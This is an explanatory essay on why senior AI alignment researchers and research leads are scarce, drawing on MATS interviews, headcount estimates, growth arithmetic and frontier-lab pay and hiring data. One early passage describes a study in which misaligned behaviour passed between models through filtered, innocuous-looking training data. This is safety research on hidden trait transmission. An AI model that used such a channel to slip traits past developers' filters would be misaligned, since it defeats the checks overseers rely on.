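# The Scarcity of Senior Alignment Researchers and Research Leads

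## What a research lead does and how many there are

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, and how to detect the ones that don't. It is part of AI safety, which also covers the misuse of AI and the security of AI systems. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, places the technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, researchers run experiments on existing models to find and reduce risks, which takes a lot of programming. At the theoretical end, they reason about systems nobody has built yet, for example by stating a property that a safe algorithm should have and then looking for an algorithm that has it.

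Researchers disagree sharply about which of these approaches will work. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they work on, some of their colleagues will probably think it useless. So somebody in every group has to choose what to work on with little evidence to guide them, and organisations report that few people can do this well. Late in 2026, Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* described safety organisations that could not grow as fast as they needed to because they could not find the right people. These organisations wanted staff who could direct their own work.

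A research lead chooses what a group investigates, judges the results and is responsible for the direction, whatever their job title. A research contributor works within a direction someone else has set. 80,000 Hours makes nearly the same distinction, with leads proposing projects, managing a team and setting its direction, while contributors focus on doing the research. In empirical work, contributors need to be better programmers than leads. Leads need more theoretical understanding and more research taste, the ability to tell before the results are in which questions and methods are likely to be worth the effort.

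Contributors can test themselves fairly easily. Google DeepMind's safety team once told would-be research engineers that if they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, it would probably want to interview them. Nobody has an equivalent test for leads, so 80,000 Hours considers whether a person could get into a good doctoral programme, on the grounds that the vast majority of leads have a PhD.

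### One project, from question to verdict

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor for several months. One group of fellows studied what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference.

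Before anyone writes code for a project like this, its lead has to decide whether the question is worth months of several people's time. There is a decent case that it is. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, after filtering out anything harmful. If traits can pass through data that looks clean, this filtering protects developers less than they think. But the hypothesis is strange, and a test of it will most likely find nothing. The lead has to rely on taste because there are no results yet.

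The research lead then has to turn the hunch into an experiment that could fail. A fondness for owls is a good trait to test because it is harmless and easy to measure, and number sequences work as training data because a reader would see no reference to owls in them. Contributors do most of the work from here, generating the sequences, training the student models and scoring the answers.

A positive result makes the lead's job harder, because the lead could now misinterpret it. Hints of owls might have leaked into the data, but the effect persisted through rigorous filtering, which counts against that. The effect might only involve animal preferences and have no bearing on safety, but the same route also transmitted misaligned behaviour. Someone also has to interpret why the effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the underlying network from which developers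 make different versions. This limit makes the finding much less worrying for a company that trains on a rival's output, but no less worrying for one that trains a new version on the output of another version built from the same base. It also suggests that the signal depends on the shared network and not on what the numbers mean.

At this point the group could investigate the mechanism, look for a defence, or publish and move everyone to another problem. The data won't be enough to determine which is best, so the lead has to decide, and then defend the decision to funders, employers and colleagues who would have used the months differently. A contributor could run all these experiments flawlessly without ever having to make such a decision, so a good record as a contributor isn't enough to tell whether someone could lead.

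### Setting a direction and supervising people

The phrase "senior researcher" covers two jobs that require different skills. One is the job just described. The other is supervision: meeting people every week, noticing that a newcomer has spent ten days stuck on something a colleague could fix in an hour, deciding who should work with whom, and telling someone that a draft isn't ready. The 80,000 Hours description of a lead includes both jobs, and in a small organisation or a university group one person often does both.

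*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) gives evidence that research vision and people skills don't always go together. It draws on 31 interviews for MATS, which trains new safety researchers by pairing them with mentors. Several interviewees at growing organisations wanted a manager who also had strong research vision, but had noticed that people with vision and taste tended to have weaker collaborative skills, such as a willingness to compromise. Because the job required those skills and existing leaders could supply the vision, they mainly looked for people skills. Nobody has measured the correlation, and this is the impression of only a handful of employers, though they were in a position to notice because they were trying to hire for both.

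In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its hiring, Zurek finds that research managers are particularly hard to hire and says that a great one need not be a great researcher. MATS recruits for the job on roughly that basis. In its advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), it asks for two to five years of experience, which can be in project management, people management, mentoring or technical research.

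Either skill can be scarce while the other is plentiful. A five-person organisation whose founder has more ideas than the staff can test has no use for another visionary and probably doesn't need a manager yet. If it grows to about twenty people, the size at which yams and colleagues found a strong need for managers, the founder runs out of time, even though the direction is still clear. More managers will not help a group in which everyone already gets a careful weekly meeting but the agenda (the connected programme of questions, with a reason why answering them would make AI safer) has gone stale.

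So a complaint that there are "not enough senior people" could call for quite different remedies. If leads could hand the weekly meetings to good managers, that would raise supervision capacity, the number of less experienced researchers whom the available leads can guide well. The gain would be limited, because somebody still has to tell newcomers whether their ideas are any good.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

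MATS uses a finer vocabulary, which turns up throughout the field's writing about hiring. yams and colleagues sort people into three types.

Connectors link theory to current experiments and originate agendas. They choose experiments based on their own theoretical picture of the problem, rather than on a hunch or what everyone else is doing. The named examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb and argue through many rival pictures.

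Iterators run experiments fast and well. Ethan Perez is the central example, and MATS also lists Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. An experienced Iterator makes strong predictions about how an experiment will turn out and knows exactly what to run next when computers are available.

Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects, or communicating, often as second-in-command to someone with stronger research taste. MATS gives itself and most other organisations that recruit and train people for the field as examples, rather than any individual. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of that recruiting and training work.

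A research lead can be an Iterator as well as a Connector. Olah and Nanda are both listed as Iterators, and both have done a lot to decide what other people in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) work on. yams and colleagues say that abilities converge with experience and that senior researchers often don't fit any single type. The types are more useful for describing where a person's sense of direction comes from. A Connector gets it from theory and argument, an Iterator develops it over many experiments, if at all, and an Amplifier can usually borrow someone else's. Demand for each type also shifts. After a further round of interviews in late 2025, MATS reported that most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work.

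### The size of the field

The best available headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In September 2025 it put the technical field at about 600 full-time equivalents and the non-technical field (policy, governance and advocacy) at about 500. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 staff. The British government's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. All these staff numbers are rough estimates and shouldn't be treated as exact. The total printed under the technical table, 645, is wrong. The table's entries add up to 629, which is the figure given in the text and includes three organisations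 that have since closed.

The omissions matter more. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected in the comments that the analysis counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work without the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The list gave his centre 10 people, and he would have said 18. The author agreed that the total is only a proxy and added that it leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other work, which probably matters a good deal inside the large companies. The analysis also overcounts in places. It lists MATS as a technical organisation with 20 staff, but most of them presumably run a training programme and do no research of their own.

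On balance, 600 looks more like a lower bound than a middle estimate. No newer figure replaces it. Zurek looked for a reliable 2026 count in the spring of that year, found none, and listed one among the things she wished somebody would publish. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. That category is much wider than technical alignment, so the two numbers don't conflict.

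Zurek expects research fellowships to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, more than three for each of the 600 full-time technical workers in the 2025 count. Some fellows will leave the field, and some will already have jobs in it. That is still a lot of people for 600 workers to absorb, and only a fraction of the 600 are in a position to guide anyone.

### Why nobody has counted the leads

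Nobody knows how large that fraction is. Zurek found anecdotes about organisations that had searched a long time for a leader, but no systematic data on whether leaders are scarce across the field.

Job titles are part of the reason research leads are hard to count. A "research scientist" may set the direction for eight people or carry out a plan made two levels up. Leading is also a matter of degree, since a doctoral student who picks a question for a professor to approve is doing some of it. Zurek points out that vacancies can also be hard to see. When a leader leaves and no successor is found, a researcher may step into management out of duty, and the post then looks filled from the outside.

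The remaining option is to use proxies, and the easiest to find is the list of mentors that each fellowship publishes. MATS's job advertisement for a *Program Talent Manager* gives figures of at least 50 mentors and 100 fellows per cohort, with at least three cohorts a year. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the mentor streams and projects of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by theme, on the reasoning that each project shows what a senior person thinks is worth pursuing. Such lists are good evidence of where leads concentrate but not of how many there are, because the same mentor can appear in several cohorts or programmes, some mentors supervise within another person's agenda, and leads who are too busy to mentor never appear.

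Another way to estimate the number of research leads is to count heads of teams. With 67 active technical organisations, there should be at least several dozen leads, even after excluding training programmes and the few one-person organisations. Large organisations will have several each. If each lead directs five to ten people, 604 staff would imply roughly 60 to 120 leads. That ratio is an assumption, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, and any gaps in the headcount also affect it.

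One could also count last authors, since the last author on a machine learning paper is by convention the senior person behind the work. But the last author is sometimes whoever raised the money, and much alignment research appears in blog posts, where the convention doesn't apply. The proxies also measure different jobs. A mentor list covers people who supervise, while a list of team heads covers people who are responsible for a group, and neither list shows which of them choose research directions well.

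Without a count of research leads, explanations for their scarcity have to rely on other evidence, and there are three competing ones. The first is that research judgement takes years of practice to develop, so a field that roughly doubled its technical staff in three years has few people who have had time to develop it. The second is that the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have hired the people with that judgement, leaving too few for everyone else. The third is that funding and hiring rules create the shortage, because money and jobs go to people who will work on existing agendas, and few of the organisations that yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 showed much interest in hiring a Connector.

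## The view that leads are few because judgement takes years to form

Researchers often wait a long time to learn whether a decision was right. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that programmers know within minutes or hours whether their code works. Researchers can usually tell within days or weeks whether an experiment was a good one, but they need weeks or months to learn whether a direction was worth following, and months to learn whether the whole project was a good idea. Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which needs plenty of good training data, and the data about the biggest decisions arrive slowest. He tells newcomers not to worry about research taste and to start with the skills they can learn faster.

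A researcher who works on one six-month project at a time will finish ten in five years. That gives them ten chances to learn whether a project was worth starting, compared with thousands to learn whether a piece of code runs. Ten is not many, particularly since a good idea can fail through bad luck and a bad one can still produce a publishable result. Judgement is even harder to learn in alignment because much of the work is meant to make future systems safer. A researcher may learn fairly soon that colleagues liked a paper, but not whether it will help with a model that doesn't exist yet.

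If judgement does form this slowly, money can't produce it quickly. A funder can double the number of salaries in a year, but that doesn't add to the number of people who have already spent five years making research decisions.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed and couldn't find. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote them up as an update to the 2024 report by yams and colleagues. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included frontier labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the conversations were about technical work. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, so for most findings readers can't tell how many of the 23 agreed.

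His main finding is that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the guidance gets worse, so an organisation that grows too quickly overwhelms its seniors, even if it has the money to grow. Organisations therefore hire experienced researchers who need very little supervision, can set an agenda and are useful right away. A junior who would be excellent after two years of guidance has trouble getting that guidance.

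Scarce supervision also makes employers wary of a bad hire, so they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They learn less from interviews, credentials and even publications. Ordinary academic references are nearly useless to them because professors praise everybody. Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer, since a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

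When Teichman asked employers what candidates lacked, they mentioned the ability to find their way around a large codebase and to coordinate across teams. He calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Frontier labs also need engineers who can build a safety technique into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People usually learn this over years in industry, and the labs mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff. According to the few governance interviews, technically strong candidates often didn't know how government institutions work, which reading alone doesn't teach.

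In response to these complaints, Teichman recommends the longer and shorter trials, structured written evaluations of each fellow by their mentors, practice on large shared codebases for technical fellows, and work inside real policy processes for governance fellows. He also recommends giving researchers a broader grounding in forecasting, the economics of computing power and the different accounts of how AI could go wrong.

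One of his findings suggests a cause other than slow learning. Some larger, well-established organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, so a larger supply of experienced researchers wouldn't have helped these organisations.

### Why AI tools could make judgement scarcer

The interviewees expected AI tools to make judgement more valuable. Some teams at frontier labs said the way they worked had changed completely in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed and sent it back with corrections. Juniors often accepted the bad code and built on it, and somebody later had to rewrite the result. Within two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer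 juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems.

It's hard to know how reliable these forecasts are. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the three types (Connector, Iterator and Amplifier) were still sound but that the emphasis was shifting. He wrote that the labs still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years, so they are looking for Iterators with extremely good taste or for people who are partly Connectors.

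If the forecasts are right, demand for leads will rise even if people learn to lead at the same speed as before. AI might also change how fast people learn and how many get the chance. A junior whose agents finish two months' work in a week will see the outcomes of many more decisions per year. But if employers stop hiring juniors because agents do their work, fewer people will get that experience.

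Hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* made the same complaint about missing independence that MATS reported. Their main difficulty was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can own and lead work independently. They would accept either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects, which suggests that they treat years as a rough sign of ability rather than a requirement. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek treats BlueDot's work as confirmation of the MATS finding. It offers some support, but the field is small and the same organisations may have spoken to both.

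Employers are well placed to know that supervisors are scarce, but much less well placed to know why. They would have reported the same shortage to MATS if the frontier labs had hired most of the experienced researchers, or if funders had never paid anyone to gain that experience.

### The arithmetic of a young field

A short calculation shows how growth alone could produce a shortage. It is an illustration and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose the field's headcount grows by a fraction g every year, nobody leaves, and everyone arrives as a beginner. The people with at least T years of experience are then exactly the people who were already in the field T years ago. The field was smaller at that time by a factor of (1 + g)^T, so their share of today's field is:

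1 / (1 + g)^T

If the field grows 25% a year and T is five years, the share is 33%. If it grows 50% a year, the share is 13%. The share doesn't depend on the size of the field, so a field of 60,000 people growing at 50% a year would be just as inexperienced as a field of 600 growing at the same rate.

Not everyone with five years' experience becomes a lead. If half of the 13% with that much experience do, and each supervises four people, they can supervise about 26% of the field. The other 87% of the field has less than five years' experience, so roughly seven in ten of them would have nobody to guide them.

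At 25% annual growth, by contrast, leads make up about 16% of the field and can supervise 66% of it. Since 67% of the field has less than five years' experience, nearly every junior can have a supervisor. If half of the experienced people lead and each lead supervises four juniors, there are two supervised juniors for every experienced person. The field can therefore be three times as large as its experienced part, so it can triple in T years without running out of supervisors. Tripling in five years takes growth of about 25% a year.

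The technical field doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is growth of 26% a year, almost exactly at the limit. The close match is a coincidence that depends on the assumed numbers, and the growth rate is uncertain. A curve fitted to estimates going back to 2010 gives 21%, but it assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The 2022 count, however, probably missed people whom a later search would have found, which would make 26% too high.

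People also leave. If a fraction d leave every year regardless of experience, and organisations hire enough beginners to replace them and still grow headcount by g, the experienced share falls to ((1 − d) / (1 + g))^T. The table shows how this share varies with T, g and d. The last column gives the fastest growth at which every junior still has a supervisor, if nobody leaves.

| Years needed (T) | Experienced share, 25% growth | Same, 10% leave each year | Experienced share, 50% growth | Same, 10% leave each year | Fastest growth with enough supervisors |
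|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 44% | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 51% | 37% | 30% | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 33% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 25% |
| 8 | 17% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 15% |

If judgement takes three years to form, a field growing at 25% a year has about twice the supervision it needs, and slow learning can't be holding it back. If it takes eight years, the field has been growing far too fast for its leads to supervise everyone. Departures matter about as much as the time judgement takes to form. If that time is five years and the field grows at 25% a year, losing a tenth of the staff each year leaves enough leads to supervise fewer than half of the juniors.

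The assumption that each lead supervises four people is also uncertain. MATS has about two fellows for each mentor. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on eight MATS fellows roughly every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, on top of leading a team of about eight. But he had been bad at getting earlier fellows to move on, so he had about 16 at the time, which he called an issue. He also tries to pick people who can already work fairly independently, which most juniors can't. With T at five years, the limit on growth falls from 25% a year to 15% if each lead can supervise only two people, and rises to 38% if each can supervise eight.

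Staff numbers also leave out most of the fellows, who need supervision. Zurek expects 2,000 or more fellows in 2026. If each needs three months of full-time guidance, together they will need as much supervision as 500 permanent juniors, in a field of about 600 people. This is probably the best reason to think that the shortage is worse than 26% growth would suggest.

### Checking the formula against a survey

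*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, about 40% of whom had been in the field for two years or more. The formula gives 64% for steady growth of 25% a year with nobody leaving. The difference may be because the field grew faster than that shortly before the survey, or because many people leave. If about a fifth of the staff left every year, 25% growth would also give about 40%.

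One reader suspected that the sample was also too junior, because busy senior people were unlikely to fill in the questionnaire. The surveyors replied that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had taken part. They had also found that 18% of the respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which is a high share for a junior sample. But some of those organisations may have been tiny, so the reader may still be partly right.

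About 75% of the respondents had been doing alignment work for more than a year, and 40% for two years or more, so roughly a third of the sample joined within a single year, around 2022. If people need about five years, this large group will start to be ready to lead in 2027, and supervisors should become easier to find unless the number of newcomers keeps growing just as fast. If employers still can't find leads in 2029, slow learning will look like a weaker explanation for the shortage.

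### How long independence takes in biomedicine

An older science gives some idea of how large T could be. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) track the age at which researchers win their first major grant to run their own project, usually an R01. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the median age was 42 in 2025 and has barely changed since 2021. For researchers with a PhD, it was 41 throughout. Someone who finishes a first degree at 22 and wins such a grant at 41 has waited 19 years.

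Much of that wait has nothing to do with judgement. In the 2025 fiscal year, 6,065 early-stage investigators applied for these grants and 1,144 received one, fewer than one in five (NIH, 2026). Many of the others were presumably capable of running a project and had to keep waiting. The median age also rose substantially through the 1990s and 2000s before levelling off. Biology may have become harder to master in those years, but tougher competition for money is at least as plausible an explanation.

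A grant's rules also affect the age of its winners. NIH has some awards aimed at researchers earlier in their careers, and the median age of winners of one of these, the DP5, was between 33 and 36. For another type of award, the U01, it was between 46 and 49. People in their early thirties can evidently persuade expert reviewers to trust them with a project when the rules favour them, but these groups are very small and highly selected, with only about a dozen DP5 winners a year.

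So 19 years is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, and most people running alignment teams can't have that much experience. If the field has grown 25% a year, about one person in 70 would have it. That is eight or nine people in a field of 600, and at least several dozen people run teams. Either alignment researchers need much less time than biomedical researchers take, or organisations put them in charge before they are ready.

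### People who led early

Nanda became a lead quickly, and his career is well documented. He writes in *About Me* that he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent the next year interning at three groups working on AI safety. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, and later on his own. He was about to join DeepMind when the podcast AXRP (2023) released an interview with him in February 2023. He expected to be an individual researcher there, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda gradually took over. Without a PhD, he was choosing his own research questions within two and a half years of graduating and was leading a team after about three.

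This is weak evidence against the view that judgement takes five years, since it is only one career and interviewers picked him because it had gone well. Podcast hosts rarely invite people who took over a team after three years and led it into a dead end. A fair estimate of T would have to include people who tried to lead early and failed, and those who never got the chance.

Nanda says he was mostly lucky. Interpretability was tiny when he joined and growing quickly, and he told 80,000 Hours that in such a field a person can become one of the most experienced people very fast for reasons that have little to do with ability. This makes his career weaker evidence about T than it first appears. When nobody in a subfield has five years' experience, an organisation that needs a lead has to choose someone with less. The new lead may be excellent, but the appointment shows only that they were the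 best person available, and they may still lack the judgement that a more mature field would demand.

Years are also a crude measure of practice. Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. If most of them worked in pairs, as his fellows do now, he watched roughly 25 projects succeed or fail besides his own. A researcher who finished two projects a year would need more than twelve years to see that many. Some of this mentoring came after he took over the team, so it can't fully explain why he was ready to lead. But it suggests how someone who starts early could catch up.

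The careers advice from 80,000 Hours contains evidence for both sides. Contributors can become leads without a doctorate, and at some large labs the two roles are becoming harder to distinguish. Exceptionally talented people have also moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but not necessarily into lead roles, and many had presumably done research before. If research in another field counts towards T, some people arrive with experience, and AI safety has more experienced people than the formula implies. Most leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years. This is consistent with a T of about five, but it is equally consistent with employers simply preferring people with doctorates.

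Defenders of the view can accept that some people are ready after two or three years, because a few exceptions do little to relieve the shortage. Suppose one person in twenty can lead after two years and everyone else needs five. In a field growing at 50% a year, about 31% of people have between two and five years' experience, so these fast learners add about 1.6% of the field to the 6.6% who already lead. The share of the field that leads can supervise rises from 26% to about 33%, and most juniors still have no supervisor. The objection succeeds only if ordinary researchers can lead after two or three years, and Nanda's career can't show that.

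## The view that frontier labs have absorbed the leads

Like Nanda, many of the field's well-known leads work at frontier labs. At least half of the eight Connectors and Iterators whom MATS named work at two companies: Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez and Chris Olah at Anthropic, and Nanda at Google DeepMind. This fits the second explanation for the shortage, that enough leads exist but a few companies employ them, though eight famous people aren't a fair sample of the field.

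On this view, a lead at a frontier lab works mostly on what the company needs, such as getting the next model ready for release. Nonprofits, universities and governments that want to hire the same person usually lose to the lab, which has far more money. Training more leads wouldn't help much, because the labs would hire the best of them too. The view can explain the shortage only if the labs employ a large share of all leads and those leads would be more useful to everyone else if they worked outside the labs.

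### Why leads join frontier labs

Nonprofits struggle most to match the access that labs give their own staff. An outside researcher can question a commercial model and study its answers. Explaining why the model gave those answers may require its weights and activations, checkpoints from earlier in training, the training data, or enough computing power to retrain it with one thing changed. Researchers can download the weights of some other models, but these are usually weaker than the best models, and their developers rarely publish the training data.

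METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how capable and how dangerous advanced AI models are, has better access than most outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with METR on risk assessments and have let it use their models for research. In 2026 some of its staff spent months investigating how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. But the public version of their report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. A lead at METR needs a company's agreement both for access and to publish their findings. A lead at the company doesn't have to negotiate for access, though they may also need permission to publish.

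A lead who joins a lab for its computing power may find that the main product gets it first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, internal projects at OpenAI struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals.

Researchers also join labs for the colleagues, so each senior hire makes it easier to attract others. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that two other AlphaFold researchers followed him shortly afterwards. None of the three is known for safety work, but safety researchers have the same reasons to follow people they admire. When a senior person leaves a five-person nonprofit for a lab, the other four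 have fewer people to learn from and now know someone at the lab, which gives them more reason to leave too.

Labs can also offer influence over what they release. At OpenAI, Andrea Vallone led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental health problems. An outsider could have documented the bad responses and recommended better ones, but only OpenAI could change ChatGPT. Influence also gives worried people a reason to stay. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left in August 2026, described safety researchers who feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but fear they may take part in enormous harm by continuing.

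### Pay and equity

The best-paying nonprofit now offers about the same salaries as the labs. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang) and *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* (IBTimes UK) give the pay for two OpenAI safety jobs connected with preparedness, the company's work on dangerous capabilities. The METR figures come from its own job advertisements, including *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) and *Research Stream Lead*.

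| Employer | Job | When advertised | Yearly pay before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | December 2025 | Up to $555,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety researcher, preparedness | May 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| METR | Research stream lead | Undated | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| METR | Research scientist | Undated, older | $158,000 to $365,000 |

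The top of METR's pay range for researchers has risen by about 38% since the older advertisement, although the two jobs may differ. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the stated range. It wants people who can do roughly what a research lead does, which is to judge the work of researchers on several different problems, give them useful feedback and notice early when something is going wrong.

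METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Business Insider in 2026 that a lack of talent, not money, was holding the organisation back. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had about 35 employees and had since secured commitments of around $71 million, roughly $2 million per employee.

This is weaker evidence about leads than it looks. In the March advertisement, METR said it was hiring mainly for the group that runs its evaluations, which needs software engineering and fast execution more than research science. So at least part of its difficulty was finding strong contributors. METR is also unusually rich. A nonprofit with a budget of $2 million would have to spend more than a fifth of it to pay one lead $450,000.

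The larger difference is equity. A nonprofit has no shares to give, and the benefits listed in METR's *Careers*, such as matched pension contributions and catered meals, don't make up for shares in a company whose value is rising fast. Suppose a lab pays a lead $450,000 a year plus shares worth $2 million, earned over four years. The lead makes $950,000 a year, or $1.95 million if the share price triples. These figures are invented, but some real ones are much larger. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. To stop staff from joining a rival startup, OpenAI reportedly offered some of them bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity of $20 million or more. Those offers went to elite AI researchers generally, and a typical safety lead probably gets far less.

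Equity may soon give people less reason to stay. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Once long-serving staff can sell their shares, some will be able to afford to work for a nonprofit salary or fund a nonprofit themselves. If equity is what has kept leads at Anthropic, a noticeable number should leave over the next two years. If they stay, access and colleagues probably matter more to them, and a funder hoping to hire them away will need to offer more than money.

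### What the flow data cover

The most widely quoted figures on movement between labs come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Of the staff hired over the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. The movement figures are about engineers. Safety leads are a tiny part of that group and may behave quite differently.

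A newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI.

Some of that difference comes from growth, since a company that is expanding quickly hires many people however many leave. If staff numbers grow by a fraction g in a year and a fraction d of the original staff leave, the company has to hire g + d, so the ratio of arrivals to departures is:

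(g + d) / d

Zeki puts yearly growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, the ratios imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and about 21% of OpenAI's left in a year. If Anthropic had grown only as fast as OpenAI, its ratio would still have been about 14 to 1, so its staff seem to leave less often. The calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025.

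Zeki's data are no better than SignalFire's for counting research leads. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so it misses any lead with a manager's title. The moves it reports are also mostly between companies. When a safety researcher moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, DeepMind has a gap to fill, but nonprofits and universities are no worse off. They lose researchers when the labs hire from them, which neither company's figures measure.

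### The dispute over METR's staff

There seems to be no public count of where senior safety researchers work in 2026. The nearest thing to one comes from an online argument about METR. Barnes claimed that METR had taken little of the field's experienced technical talent, because only two or three of its employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining. She said she tracked this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

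A critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff page and listed 14 people, including Barnes, who had been around AI safety for years, many for four to eight. He argued that they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Barnes replied name by name. Hjalmar Wijk had joined partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and Nikola Jurkovic straight from his first degree. Others had worked on policy or made grants. She accepted Lawrence Chan as an example and added David Rein, whom the critic had missed. She conceded that her original claim was an overstatement, but maintained that METR hadn't done much harm to the supply of technical safety researchers.

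Much of the disagreement was about what counts as talent. Barnes counted people who had already done the technical job full time, while the critic counted people who had cared about the problem for years and could have been useful elsewhere. Another participant thought that general, entrepreneurial and communication skills were scarcer than technical ones. Barnes's count is more relevant to the supply of research leads, because if someone she hired out of university now leads research, METR has added a lead to the field without taking one from anyone else.

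By contrast, Barnes named 30 people at Anthropic who, as far as she could remember, had several years' experience of technical safety work before they joined. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them, and thought there might be another 30 she was unsure about. One participant agreed with her about METR and thought that Anthropic's effect on the talent available to everyone else had been massively negative. He thought DeepMind's effect had been moderately negative, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London.

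Her list is better evidence than the general impression, and it only partly supports the view that labs have absorbed the leads. Of the 30 researchers on it, 21 had gained their experience on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so labs have produced leads as well as absorbed them. The other nine, including Hubinger, Perez and Sam Bowman, had come from universities or nonprofits. Losing them is still a real loss, because if each would otherwise have supervised four people, organisations outside the labs could have trained 36 more juniors at a time.

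The list also gives a rough idea of Anthropic's share of research leads. If half of the 30 veterans lead research, Anthropic has 15 of the 60 to 120 leads who might exist in the whole field, or between an eighth and a quarter. If all of them do, its share is between a quarter and a half. The 2025 headcount suggests a smaller role for the labs, since it found only 14% of the field's technical staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its figure of 40 people for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with 30 veterans and perhaps 30 more, although Barnes's list includes founders such as Jared Kaplan, whose job now covers much more than safety. But even if the three labs had three times as many safety staff as the headcount found, they would employ about a third of the field.

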